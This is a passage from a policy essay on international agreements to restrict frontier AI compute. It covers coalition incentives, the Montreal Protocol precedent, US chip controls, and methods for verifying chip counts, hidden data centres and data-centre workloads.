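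| Members that hold back | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – |

Three members would get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 each, so a coalition of three would not act. Four members get 0.5 each. If one of them left, the other three would give up and everybody would get nothing, so all four stay. A fifth member would get 1.5, but it would get 4 if it left, because the other four would continue. The coalition therefore stops at four, although all ten states would be better off if everybody joined.

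Making restraint less burdensome does not help in this model. If restraint meant giving up only 1.5, two members would be enough to make it worthwhile, and the coalition would stop at two.

Penalties on outsiders help. A state that leaves a coalition of five or more saves 3.5 and loses a benefit of 1, so it gains 2.5. A penalty of 2.5 on outsiders cancels that gain and makes a coalition of all ten states stable. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed "climate clubs" that work this way. Members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from everyone else. Simulations of 15 regions suggested that small tariffs could hold a large club together at moderate carbon prices but worked less well at high ones. A strict AI regime would face the same difficulty, because the more countries have to give up to join, the larger the penalty for staying out has to be.

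Trade penalties are also weak while a coalition is small. Suppose each member's restrictions impose a loss of 0.5 on an outsider. Four members would then impose a loss of 2, too little to make anyone join. Six would impose a loss of 3, and the remaining states would do better by joining. A treaty can address this by entering into force only when a sixth state has signed, so that the first few members don't have to restrain themselves while the penalty is still too weak.

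Cutting emissions achieves something even if only four of ten countries do it, but with superintelligence, one reckless outsider could cancel the benefit for everyone. Suppose each state gets a benefit of 10 if all ten hold back, and nothing if even one does not. A state that left would then give up 6.5 and gain nothing, so full membership would be stable without any penalty.

But that holds only if all ten governments see the danger in the same way. If one did not, the other nine would each lose 3.5 and get nothing in return. That government could also demand a large payment for its cooperation. Each of the nine would gain 6.5 from its membership, so together they could pay it up to 58.5 without ending up worse off.

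Eradicating smallpox posed a similar problem, because an outbreak anywhere could have spread the disease again. Richer countries helped pay for vaccination in poorer ones until the last natural case, in Somalia in 1977. With AI, however, the last holdout could be a superpower, which would be much harder to pay off or punish.

### The Montreal Protocol

The best precedent for combining penalties with benefits is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out CFCs, the refrigerants and propellants that destroy the ozone layer. The treaty could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's consumption. It took effect in January 1989.

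Members of the Montreal Protocol had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990. By 1993 they also had to stop exporting CFCs to non-members and buying CFC-containing products such as refrigerators from them. A country that stayed outside could keep using CFCs, but it would lose a source of supply and a large part of its export market. The treaty made an exception for non-members that kept to its limits and reported their data. Taiwan could not join, but it phased out CFCs on much the same schedule as members did. An AI agreement could use a similar exception for Taiwan, whose participation Beijing would otherwise resist.

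Trade restrictions alone did not persuade China and India to join the Montreal Protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to pay for the transition in developing countries. Developing countries also got ten more years to meet the limits. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol. In the end, so few countries remained outside that the trade restrictions were hardly needed.

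Frontier AI would be harder to restrict than CFCs. Chemical companies were already developing substitutes for CFCs, so countries could give up the chemicals and keep their refrigerators. There is no obvious substitute for a more capable AI model. The United States, the largest producer of CFCs, also wanted strict limits on them, whereas the current American administration does not want strict limits on AI. Even with these advantages, the CFC ban created a black market in the 1990s, and smugglers brought large quantities into the United States.

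### What a coalition could offer

Benefits attract members only if the coalition can withhold them from outsiders. It can withhold access to computers and AI models, but not safety from superintelligence, which a country enjoys whether or not it has joined.

A coalition could share time on its members' data centres. Setting aside half a percent of the world's compute would provide about 100,000 H100-equivalents, almost a third of what India has today. The chips would stay where members could watch them, and a country that left the coalition would lose access at once. The history of nuclear exports suggests that this would be safer than handing out chips. But some governments would object that they had accepted limits and still depended on foreign computers.

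Members could also receive AI applications that the coalition considers safe. Scher and colleagues would preserve access to current applications under their agreement. A ban looks much less attractive if hospitals and businesses have to give up tools they already use. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would commit its members to work out ways of sharing the benefits of safe AI globally. This promise is vague, and because it covers the whole world, it gives no country a particular reason to sign. The money for phasing out CFCs worked better as an incentive because it went only to members.

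Technical aid would be cheaper. Many countries lack the staff to inspect a data centre or test a model for dangerous abilities. A coalition could train officials and pay for equipment, which would help members comply and give the coalition better information about the chips on their territory.

As penalties for countries outside their agreement, Scher and colleagues propose export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, followed by sanctions. A coalition could also refuse to buy AI services from outsiders, much as the Montreal Protocol closed markets to products containing CFCs. This may be harder to enforce, because customs officers can recognise a refrigerator but a foreign model may run undetected behind an ordinary website.

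### The middle-power agreement of 2025

The agreement that Amadori, Alfour and colleagues propose, which countries could start without the superpowers, relies mostly on penalties. They argue that middle powers can't win a race to superintelligence or stop one on their own, and may end up making a "Vassal's Wager", in which they ally with a superpower and hope it respects their sovereignty after it has won.

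Amadori and colleagues propose an agreement that would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 percent of both the world's GDP and its population. The European Union and India together would roughly meet both conditions. Members would impose comprehensive export controls on AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. They would also join a system for verifying limits on AI development, for which Amadori and colleagues suggest MIRI's draft.

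The agreement would define red lines for AI research in advance and attach a response to each. As a non-member country pursued more dangerous research, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, then complete economic isolation. Members would act at the same time, so the country would know what to expect and could not retaliate against one member alone. In the most extreme cases, members could treat dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

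Amadori and colleagues expect membership to become more attractive as the coalition grows. Eventually one superpower might join because doing so would seriously weaken the other, and the last holdout would be isolated. The sooner the coalition started, the more it could achieve through diplomacy and trade, because a superpower that thought superintelligence was within reach might accept enormous economic losses for a chance at total victory.

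One objection is that the United States or China would retaliate long before then. Either could put pressure on individual members instead of confronting the whole coalition. The United States, for example, could threaten one member with tariffs and offer another better access to chips, until leaving early looked sensible. *The promise of a middle-power alliance* (Bertoldi and Buti, 2026) describes this as the normal position of middle powers, which have to comply with the superpowers' demands or face retaliation unless they resist together.

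One of the proposal's drafters conceded that the first version had not dealt with members defecting, and suggested very heavy penalties for it. The drafter thought conviction would do more to keep members in, because a government that believes even the best outcome of superintelligence would end its state will be hard to tempt away. Strong economic measures might also slow the superpowers and give middle powers time to build their military deterrence.

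This reply is candid but does not solve the problem. Penalties against a defector lose much of their force if a superpower compensates the defector for its losses. Very few governments today hold the required belief about superintelligence, and voters living through an embargo might not share it. The 20 percent threshold also looks low next to the two thirds of consumption that the Montreal Protocol required, though a much higher one would be hard to reach without the United States or China. The self-defence clause is the least convincing part, because both superpowers have nuclear weapons.

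The milder measures look more useful. The members account for a fifth of the world's GDP, so their testing rules would matter to American AI companies, which need revenue to pay for their data centres.

### When controls serve one country's lead

A penalty encourages a country to join only if joining ends the penalty. In Barrett's example, a penalty of 2.5 that applied to members as well as outsiders would leave the coalition with four members. The American chip controls don't encourage China to join an agreement in this way, because Washington has not publicly offered to lift them in return for limits on frontier AI.

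American officials mostly justify the controls by the need to stay ahead. House China committee chairman John Moolenaar said the rule on rented chips would help protect America's lead in AI, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The Department of Justice's head of national security promised to protect "the American advantage" in chips when the department announced Lui's arrest. Chhabra also wants the United States and its allies to keep as large a lead as possible. If China expects the controls to continue whatever it does, it has little reason to accept limits on its own AI. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures in response to the November rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

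Supporters of the controls argue that a larger lead gives the United States more leverage in negotiations. That is plausible, but the leverage is useful only if Washington is prepared to trade it away. It could announce which restrictions it would relax, and in what order, if China accepted limits that others could check. The H200 licences show that Washington can attach detailed conditions to a sale. Those conditions covered quantities, customers and security, but did not require buyers to test their models or limit their training.

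Offering chips to China would still be awkward, because the United States would have to insist on monitoring them after delivery. China might refuse, since it already suspected the H200 chip of having hidden vulnerabilities and has little confidence that American policy will stay the same. The two countries might agree more easily on access to safe models or to equipment for making less advanced chips.

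The US and Chinese governments can still reach narrower understandings while the controls are in place. After Trump and Xi met in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But the agreement did not require either country to give up any compute, and VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included it.

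## Counting chips and finding hidden data centres

Any agreement that limits compute has to begin with each side knowing roughly how many AI chips the other has and where they are. Otherwise, the limits apply only to the chips that a government chooses to show. Governments can track chips from the factory onwards and search for undeclared data centres. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the search is the part most likely to fail as training becomes more efficient, because smaller sites are harder to find.

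### From the factory to the scrapyard

The count would start in the factories. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, according to Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. In notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, MIRI suggests monitoring memory production, chip manufacture, packaging, testing and server assembly. Inspectors could then compare the records from each stage. If a packaging plant receives five million stacks of high-bandwidth memory for a chip that uses five, it should be able to account for about a million chips, including defective ones. The factories also make phone chips, but AI chips are easy to recognise by their large memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices.

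Every finished chip would go into a registry with its serial number, owner and location, and owners would report each sale or move. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up such a registry in less than a year. To check it, inspectors would visit declared data centres and look for a random sample of the chips. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing and inspectors look for n of them, the probability that they notice is about

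1 − (1 − f)^n.

If a data centre registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 3,200 of them elsewhere, inspectors who looked for just 93 chips would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Spot counts therefore take little work, but the inspectors have to choose the chips themselves, and an owner could still use chips elsewhere between visits. Scher and Thiergart would add cameras and guarded exits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking data centres for hidden rooms where unregistered chips could run.

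Chips also break, so an owner can claim that missing ones failed. At the rate Meta reported, 100,000 H100s would have about 8,000 faults a year. An owner who could write off that many chips without showing the broken ones would have enough for two hidden clusters of 3,200 chips each. The registry should therefore remove a chip only after an inspector has matched its serial number and watched the owner destroy it.

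### What a location check can show

Chips can also report where they are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one popular method. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip answers with a digital signature that proves its identity. The delay gives a maximum distance to the chip, since signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer.

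A chip that answers the server quickly must be near it, but a slow answer doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may be congested. The check doesn't identify the building or show what the chip is computing. A chip that is switched off or disconnected sends no answer, so inspectors would have to visit when a chip doesn't respond.

The method also relies on the secret key the chip signs with. Anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place. MIRI's *Summary* warned in March 2026 that current chips are not designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker. Their security may be good enough to catch a smuggler, but a government with physical access to its own chips is a much stronger opponent. Scher and Thiergart estimated that more secure chips would take at least two years to develop. A tamper-proof add-on for existing chips might take one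 to two years, plus another year to produce and fit.

The United States is close to requiring location checks on the AI chips it exports. A House committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Chipmakers would have to track their advanced processors and tell the government if they suspected any had reached prohibited users, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the bill would let them use inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips, and that a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found signals the cheapest method.

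The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Yet Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him they could comply, though never in writing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to attach the bill to the annual defence package. Congress still has to pass the package, which it has done every year for half a century.

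Nvidia itself has begun to require tracking. Its Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in December 2025, measures a chip's power use, temperature and network delay. The chip signs these data with a certificate that Nvidia builds in during production, as CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026) explains. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the software compulsory for some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI, and promised to check customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 processors. That is about half a percent of the world's frontier AI chips.

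These American measures would need considerable changes before an international agreement could rely on them. The data go to Nvidia and the US Commerce Department, so China would have to trust an American company's reports about American chips, and it would probably regard tracking of its own chips as espionage. Both sides would have to examine the software, and Huawei's chips would need to run it too. The Chip Security Act also provides no way to switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans a stricter bill for next year that would require every advanced processor to confirm it has a valid licence before it can operate.

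### How large a hidden site would be

Unregistered chips would not answer a location check, so inspectors would have to find the building instead. Its size depends on the violation. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. To complete 10^25 operations in that time, a violator needs

10^25 / (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 3,200 chips.

The chips draw about 4.5 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts each including servers and cooling. A run of 10^27 operations takes 100 times as many chips and 100 times as much power.

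| | 10^25 operations in 90 days | 10^27 operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 3,200 | 320,000 |
| Power | 4.5 megawatts | 450 megawatts |
| To a satellite | A commercial building with rather a lot of cooling | A large campus with rows of cooling equipment and its own substation |
| To a power company | A steady load equal to about 4,000 American homes | Nearly half the output of a large nuclear reactor |

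The larger site would be very hard to hide, but the smaller one could be mistaken for something else. A violator willing to take a year could finish the 10^25 run at an even smaller site, with about 800 chips and little more than one megawatt of power.

Better algorithms further reduce the size of the data centre needed. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 320,000 chips today would take about 12,000 in three years and 4,000 in four. The work new chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If both trends continue, the 450-megawatt site would shrink to about 4 megawatts within three years. An agreement that restricted research and chip sales would slow these trends, but people would still know the methods they had already learned.

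### Evidence from outside

Most ways of looking for a hidden site are older than AI. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, drawing on nuclear inspections, export controls and financial regulation. Five work without the suspected state's permission: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Arms control experts call such methods national technical means. Three others require letting inspectors in, and the remaining two require chips that report their location or use. Later lists are longer, such as the 28 mechanisms in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), but a state that suspects a rival would still begin with much the same sources.

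Large data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but must shed about 10 megawatts of heat. Operators tend to cool sites of that size with cooling towers or large water chillers, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit into a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a test in which an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. The 4.5-megawatt site would therefore be in the range where satellite detection starts to become unreliable.

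Infrared images also show heat, which is harder to disguise than a building's appearance. They still can't distinguish AI from other computing, and a state that invests heavily in concealment can weaken the evidence from both heat and appearance. Satellite images are most useful for checking other sources. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an independent check on building permits and company statements, which are not reliable enough alone.

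Electricity records can show what happens inside a building that looks ordinary. An office uses less power at night, while a computing cluster training an AI model draws almost the same amount around the clock. But so do cold stores, telephone exchanges, some factories and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 such mines in the United States. Foreign investigators would also need the power company's help or a spy with access to its data. A site with its own power supply might not appear in the records.

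Purchases can reveal a data centre before it opens. Besides chips, it needs transformers, cooling equipment and network hardware, and the suppliers keep records. Customs officers can compare one country's exports with another's imports, the method that exposed the gap in server trade between Malaysia and China. Banks can flag unusual payments. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which checks foreign buyers of American weapons before and after delivery, shows that a government can follow up on such leads abroad. These records are less useful against a state that makes its own chips or bought them years ago.

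Insiders can reveal activity that cameras cannot detect. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016 three whistleblowers revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, which led to a settlement of $415 million and awards of $83 million. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). But an engineer on a secret state project would risk far more than a banker and could hardly collect a reward without leaving the country. Western governments understood the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when Pasechnik defected, 14 years after the treaty banning such weapons came into force. Regular private interviews with known AI researchers might produce information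 sooner.

### The chance of catching a covert project

The most optimistic estimates come from discussions of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. They estimate that verification hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the project expects customer records and visible sites to account for 98.5 percent of existing chips, and calculates that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage if it hid the other 1.5 percent.

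Of China's current stock of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, 1.5 percent would be about 40,000. That many could complete a dozen runs of 10^25 operations in 90 days, or one run of 10^27 in two years. So even if the estimate is right, an agreement could account for nearly all the chips and still miss many violations of a low limit. The forecast of more than a decade also depends on a very uncertain factor, how fast a small, isolated project could improve its algorithms.

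So far, public investigators have achieved much less. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them, but had located the buildings for only 15 percent. Epoch AI looked only for the largest sites and relied on public sources, so governments with access to sales records and intelligence should do considerably better. The 98.5 percent is still a forecast, though. *How to Catch a GPU* is more cautious and does not rule out that a state could actively conceal sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

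Neither estimate gives the probability of catching a covert project, which depends on all the sources together. Suppose there are four, and each has a 40 percent chance of revealing it. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.6^4 ≈ 87 percent.

But the sources are unlikely to fail independently, because a state that is good at secrecy will disguise the building, screen the staff and hide the purchases. Suppose half of all violators are this careful, and each source has a 10 percent chance of exposing a careful violator and a 70 percent chance of exposing a careless one. The average for each source is still 40 percent, but the four together now catch 34 percent of careful violators and 99 percent of careless ones, or 67 percent overall. In the earlier example with a gain of 10 and a penalty of 5, that would barely deter cheating. Careful violators would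 not be deterred at all if they knew how well they could hide.

Combining sources helps investigators rule out innocent buildings. If a satellite search of 10,000 buildings wrongly flags 1 percent, inspectors have 100 false leads. A second source with the same error rate would reduce them to about one, provided its mistakes were independent. But errors can coincide. A cryptocurrency mine looks suspicious in both heat images and electricity records, so comparing the two would not clear it. Customs records might, if they showed that the owner had bought mining machines. Investigators therefore gain more from a different kind of evidence than from another satellite.

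### Why follow the chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than rely on finding data centres, mainly because a violator can divide a large training run among several sites. A run that needs 100,000 H100s could use 20 sites with 5,000 each. Every site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Dividing the run might make it 30 percent more expensive, but a government determined to cheat would pay. A regime that searched only for giant buildings would therefore give violators a good reason to use small ones. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues, however, that a combination of methods would make it highly unlikely for such an operation to stay secret.

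Searching for buildings also brings inspectors to many places that have nothing to do with AI. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts, and there are thousands of smaller ones. In 2024 over 80 percent of data centres' electricity went to computing other than AI. Some data centres run secret government networks, which any state would be reluctant to open to foreigners. Chips, by contrast, are what the rules cover, and they come from a few factories.

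This argument is convincing for new chips, especially if the compute limit is low. If a limit applied only to data centres with more than 50,000 chips, searching for buildings might be enough. Scher and Thiergart want governments to count chips and search for buildings in any case. The two methods also support each other. If every new chip goes from the factory to a monitored site, hidden data centres cannot grow, and investigators can concentrate on chips that left the factory before tracking began.

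### Sixteen chips

MIRI wants to bring almost all AI chips, including those in small clusters, into monitored data centres. Its draft treaty would apply to any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025 and draw about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as a public charger for one electric car.

The notes on *If Anyone Builds It* explain the limit of 16 H100s. In a fast, less precise mode of calculation, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 operations, where the treaty's approval rule begins, and two years to reach its ban at 10^24. Someone with a cluster just below the limit could therefore break the approval rule easily, but breaking the ban would take much longer. MIRI expects that the limit might have to fall further, perhaps to eight.

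Large data centres could stay where they are and keep their owners, but would have to accept monitoring. The owners of smaller clusters might have to move their machines into a larger data centre and use them over the internet. MIRI doesn't consider this a heavy burden, since many companies already rent computers that way. For a university laboratory with 24 H100s, it might only mean a slower connection and an extra bill. A hospital that keeps patients' records on its own machines could have a more serious objection. Scher and Thiergart suggest offsetting the cost with tax incentives or cheap public computing for universities and start-ups that move their chips.

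Hobbyists would hardly notice the rule, because very few people own that much hardware and a few old game consoles would not come close. The treaty would let people keep small numbers of chips without registering each one. Governments would only have to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent and notice anyone assembling a cluster.

The rule would be difficult to enforce. MIRI considers sites with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy, but is unsure about 1,000 and expects sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Satellites don't help at that size, so the police would have to rely on sales records, financial data and interviews with technicians. This could work if the government wanted to find the chips, but MIRI acknowledges that a government hiding them could mislead foreign inspectors who only supervised the police.

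MIRI therefore also describes a gradual version, in which countries would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and those with more than 10,000 within the following 30 days. A similar compromise worked in 1963, when the Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. A gradual schedule would give governments more time to hide small clusters, but a country could verify the first steps before it accepted the more intrusive ones.

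### Chips from before the agreement

Tracking new chips does not account for those that already exist. Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a particular company, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller and unknown owners. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that investigators could identify many of these owners, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. If these were as fast as H100s, they could complete about 300 runs of 10^25 operations in 90 days, or three of 10^27. No single owner is likely to have all of them, so a million is a rough upper limit on the number of chips in the largest hidden cluster.

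A baseline inventory could produce a tighter limit for each country. Inspectors would add up all the chips a country had made or imported and subtract those they could explain:

unexplained = made + imported − exported − destroyed − counted.

Suppose records show that a country acquired 3 million H100-equivalents, give or take 5 percent. It can prove that it exported or destroyed 200,000, and inspectors count 2.7 million. That leaves 100,000 unexplained, but the error in the records is 150,000, so the country could be hiding up to 250,000. With those it could finish a run of 10^27 operations in under four months. If better records reduced the error to 30,000 and the country explained all but 10,000 of the missing chips, it could be hiding at most 40,000. The same run would then take two years, which gives the other side much more time to find the site. Housed together, those 40,000 chips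 would draw 56 megawatts, well within the range satellites can recognise.

Nuclear inspectors have done something similar. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The IAEA compared the operating records of South Africa's enrichment plant with the country's declared uranium, and concluded in 1993 that the amounts were consistent. But South Africa wanted the world to believe its declaration and opened its archives. A government hiding a reserve would be much less helpful.

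China would be the hardest case. Nvidia has sales records for the chips it sold there legally, but outsiders know much less about how many Huawei has made, and Epoch AI's low and high estimates for smuggled chips alone differ by 1.3 million. Inspectors would need the production records of SMIC and Huawei as well as Nvidia's. Chinese companies would also have to declare chips they had acquired illegally, and few would do so if it exposed them or their suppliers to American prosecution. An amnesty for chips declared by a certain date would be hard to defend in Washington, but it might uncover more of them than years of searching.

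## Checking what declared data centres are doing

Even if inspectors knew the location of every AI chip in a country, they would not know what the chips were computing. The owner has to show that the chips are being used within the agreed limit, such as a ban on training above a compute threshold, without revealing its models, its customers' data or its military work to a rival. Specialists call this problem workload verification.

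### Accounting for chip time

Scher and Thiergart describe a basic approach called compute accounting. The host keeps a log of what its chips did, the other side checks the log, and the host argues that the unexplained chip time is too little for a violation. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. A training run of 10^25 operations would use about 7 million of them, or 3.2 percent. To rule out a single run of that size, the host has to explain about 97 percent of its chip time. Under MIRI's proposed ban on training above 10^24 operations, it would have to explain 99.7 percent.

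A dishonest host might misdescribe a job, for instance by declaring training as inference, or leave it out of the log. Inspectors can catch a false description by rerunning the job, but this doesn't work for unlogged jobs, so they also need a way to detect those.

### Watching the network

Inspectors could measure the traffic in a data centre's cables and the power use of its chips to infer what the chips are doing. During training, thousands of chips each process part of the data and then exchange gradients, the corrections to the model's weights, every few seconds. During inference, mostly text goes in and out. According to MIRI, this method works much better if the host first lets inspectors observe sample jobs, so that they know what harmless use looks like. But a host can cheat by imitating the harmless pattern.

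A stricter method records the contents of the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing devices called taps on all the cables between a data centre and the outside world. A tap turns each batch of data into a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint. Anyone who has the data can calculate the same hash, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct the data from it. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the host keeps the data. If the inspectors later ask about a particular hash, the host has to produce the data that match it, so it can't rewrite its records.

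Neither government has to trust the other's electronics. An optical splitter, which in its simplest form is strands of glass fused together, copies the outgoing signal so that the host can recalculate every hash the inspectors receive. The device rewrites the parts of each data packet where the host could hide a message and evens out the packets' timing. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

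These taps are meant to stop anyone from getting the results of a hidden training run out of the building unnoticed, but they do not stop the run itself. They work only if guards and sensors close off every other route.

### Limiting the links

The parties could also make large training runs impractical by slowing the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and the gradient for each takes one byte. A link limited to 10 megabytes a second would need about 28 hours to send one full set of gradients, but it could easily carry text. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not to any code, and the equipment would need only minor changes.

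A single group of chips could still train a model. At the speed used earlier, 128 H100s would need over six years to reach 10^25 operations but only seven and a half months to reach 10^24, so this method suits a high threshold better than a low one. Researchers are also developing ways to train with much less communication, although it is unclear how well these would work for frontier models.

Reinforcement learning is a more immediate problem. In this form of training, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour what worked. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which are ordinary inference and need little communication. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that current prototypes would probably be ineffective for this reason.

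Regular memory wipes could make slow links more effective by preventing a forbidden model from building up in a group of chips over weeks. Inspectors would fill a machine's memory with random data and request parts of it back. If the machine returned them correctly, its memory would have no room for anything else. *Memory Wipes*, by the engineering firm Amodo Design, reports initial experiments with Nvidia's H200 chips. It estimates that wiping a newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours with its disks, which are slow to write, and about 43 minutes without them. Frequent wipes would therefore be practical only if the host kept its disks outside the monitored groups.

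### Recomputing random samples

MIRI published a more complete design in June 2026. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system for existing data centres that combines taps with repeated calculations:

1. Taps hash the traffic in and out of a group of servers, and both governments receive the hashes.
2. The host stores the data and writes a manifest, a list of the jobs that it says produced them.
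3. The inspecting government later picks hashes at random, and the host feeds the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside its own data centre.
4. Computers supplied by the host, the inspecting government and a third party each repeat the job, compare the result with the record and check whether the rules allowed it.
5. If the computers agree, they release a short verdict to both governments and nothing else.

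The host fails the check if it can't produce data that match the hash. If the repeated job gives a different result, the two sides investigate.

Storing the data should be affordable. Chatbot services often send their answers one token at a time, with about 200 bytes of packaging around each, so an answer of 500 tokens takes up about 100 kilobytes. Cankaya assumes that a fleet of 200,000 chips handles about 17 billion requests a day. One day's answers would then fill about 85 hard disks of 20 terabytes each, which would cost little compared with the chips.

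Making a repeated job give the same result is harder. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and a tiny difference can change a word in the output. *DiFR* (2025) cites an experiment in which a model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even with settings that should always select the most likely token. In the *DiFR* method, both sides use the same random numbers to select tokens, which removes most of the variation. The method then measures how far the output differs from what the declared model should produce. Cankaya also proposes that the host record its hardware, its software and the number of requests it processed together, which should make exact repetition possible.

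The fast chips that repeat the jobs might themselves be rigged. Cankaya suggests giving them the input but not the result the host declared, so that a rigged chip can't fake a match. A much simpler device, which the inspecting government trusts, would compare the chips' output with the declared result.

### How many samples are enough

Repeating all the work would take a second data centre, so inspectors would check only a sample. The formula for spot counts of registered chips works here too. If a fraction f of the recorded segments, such as single requests, breaks the rule and inspectors check n of them at random, they catch at least one violation with probability

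1 − (1 − f)^n.

For f = 1 percent and n = 300, this gives 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 percent.

| Segments checked | If 1% break the rule | If 0.1% break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of segments that break the rule and hardly at all on the total number of segments, so 300 checks are as informative about a billion segments as about a million. If segments represent equal amounts of chip time, a run of 10^25 operations makes up 3.2 percent of 90 days' work at the 100,000-chip data centre, and 93 checks would have a 95 percent chance of catching it. The same run would make up only 0.12 percent of the work done by the 2.7 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates for all of China, and inspectors would need about 2,500 checks for the same chance of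 catching it. For a run of 10^24 operations, they would need about 25,000.

This calculation assumes that the records are complete, since sampling cannot reveal work that was never recorded. It also assumes that inspectors choose segments at random, so the host must commit to its records before it learns which ones they will pick. Finally, it assumes that the test detects every violation in the segments checked. If it detects only half of them, the 95 percent chance of detection falls to 78 percent. If the host finds a disguise that always works, inspectors will catch nothing, however many segments they check.

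Honest hosts will fail some checks too. If technical faults spoil one segment in a thousand, 3,000 checks will produce about three false alarms. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if governments treated every fault as a violation, but that excusing faults too readily would weaken deterrence. The two sides would have to test the equipment in advance to learn how often it fails, and agree on how to investigate a mismatch.

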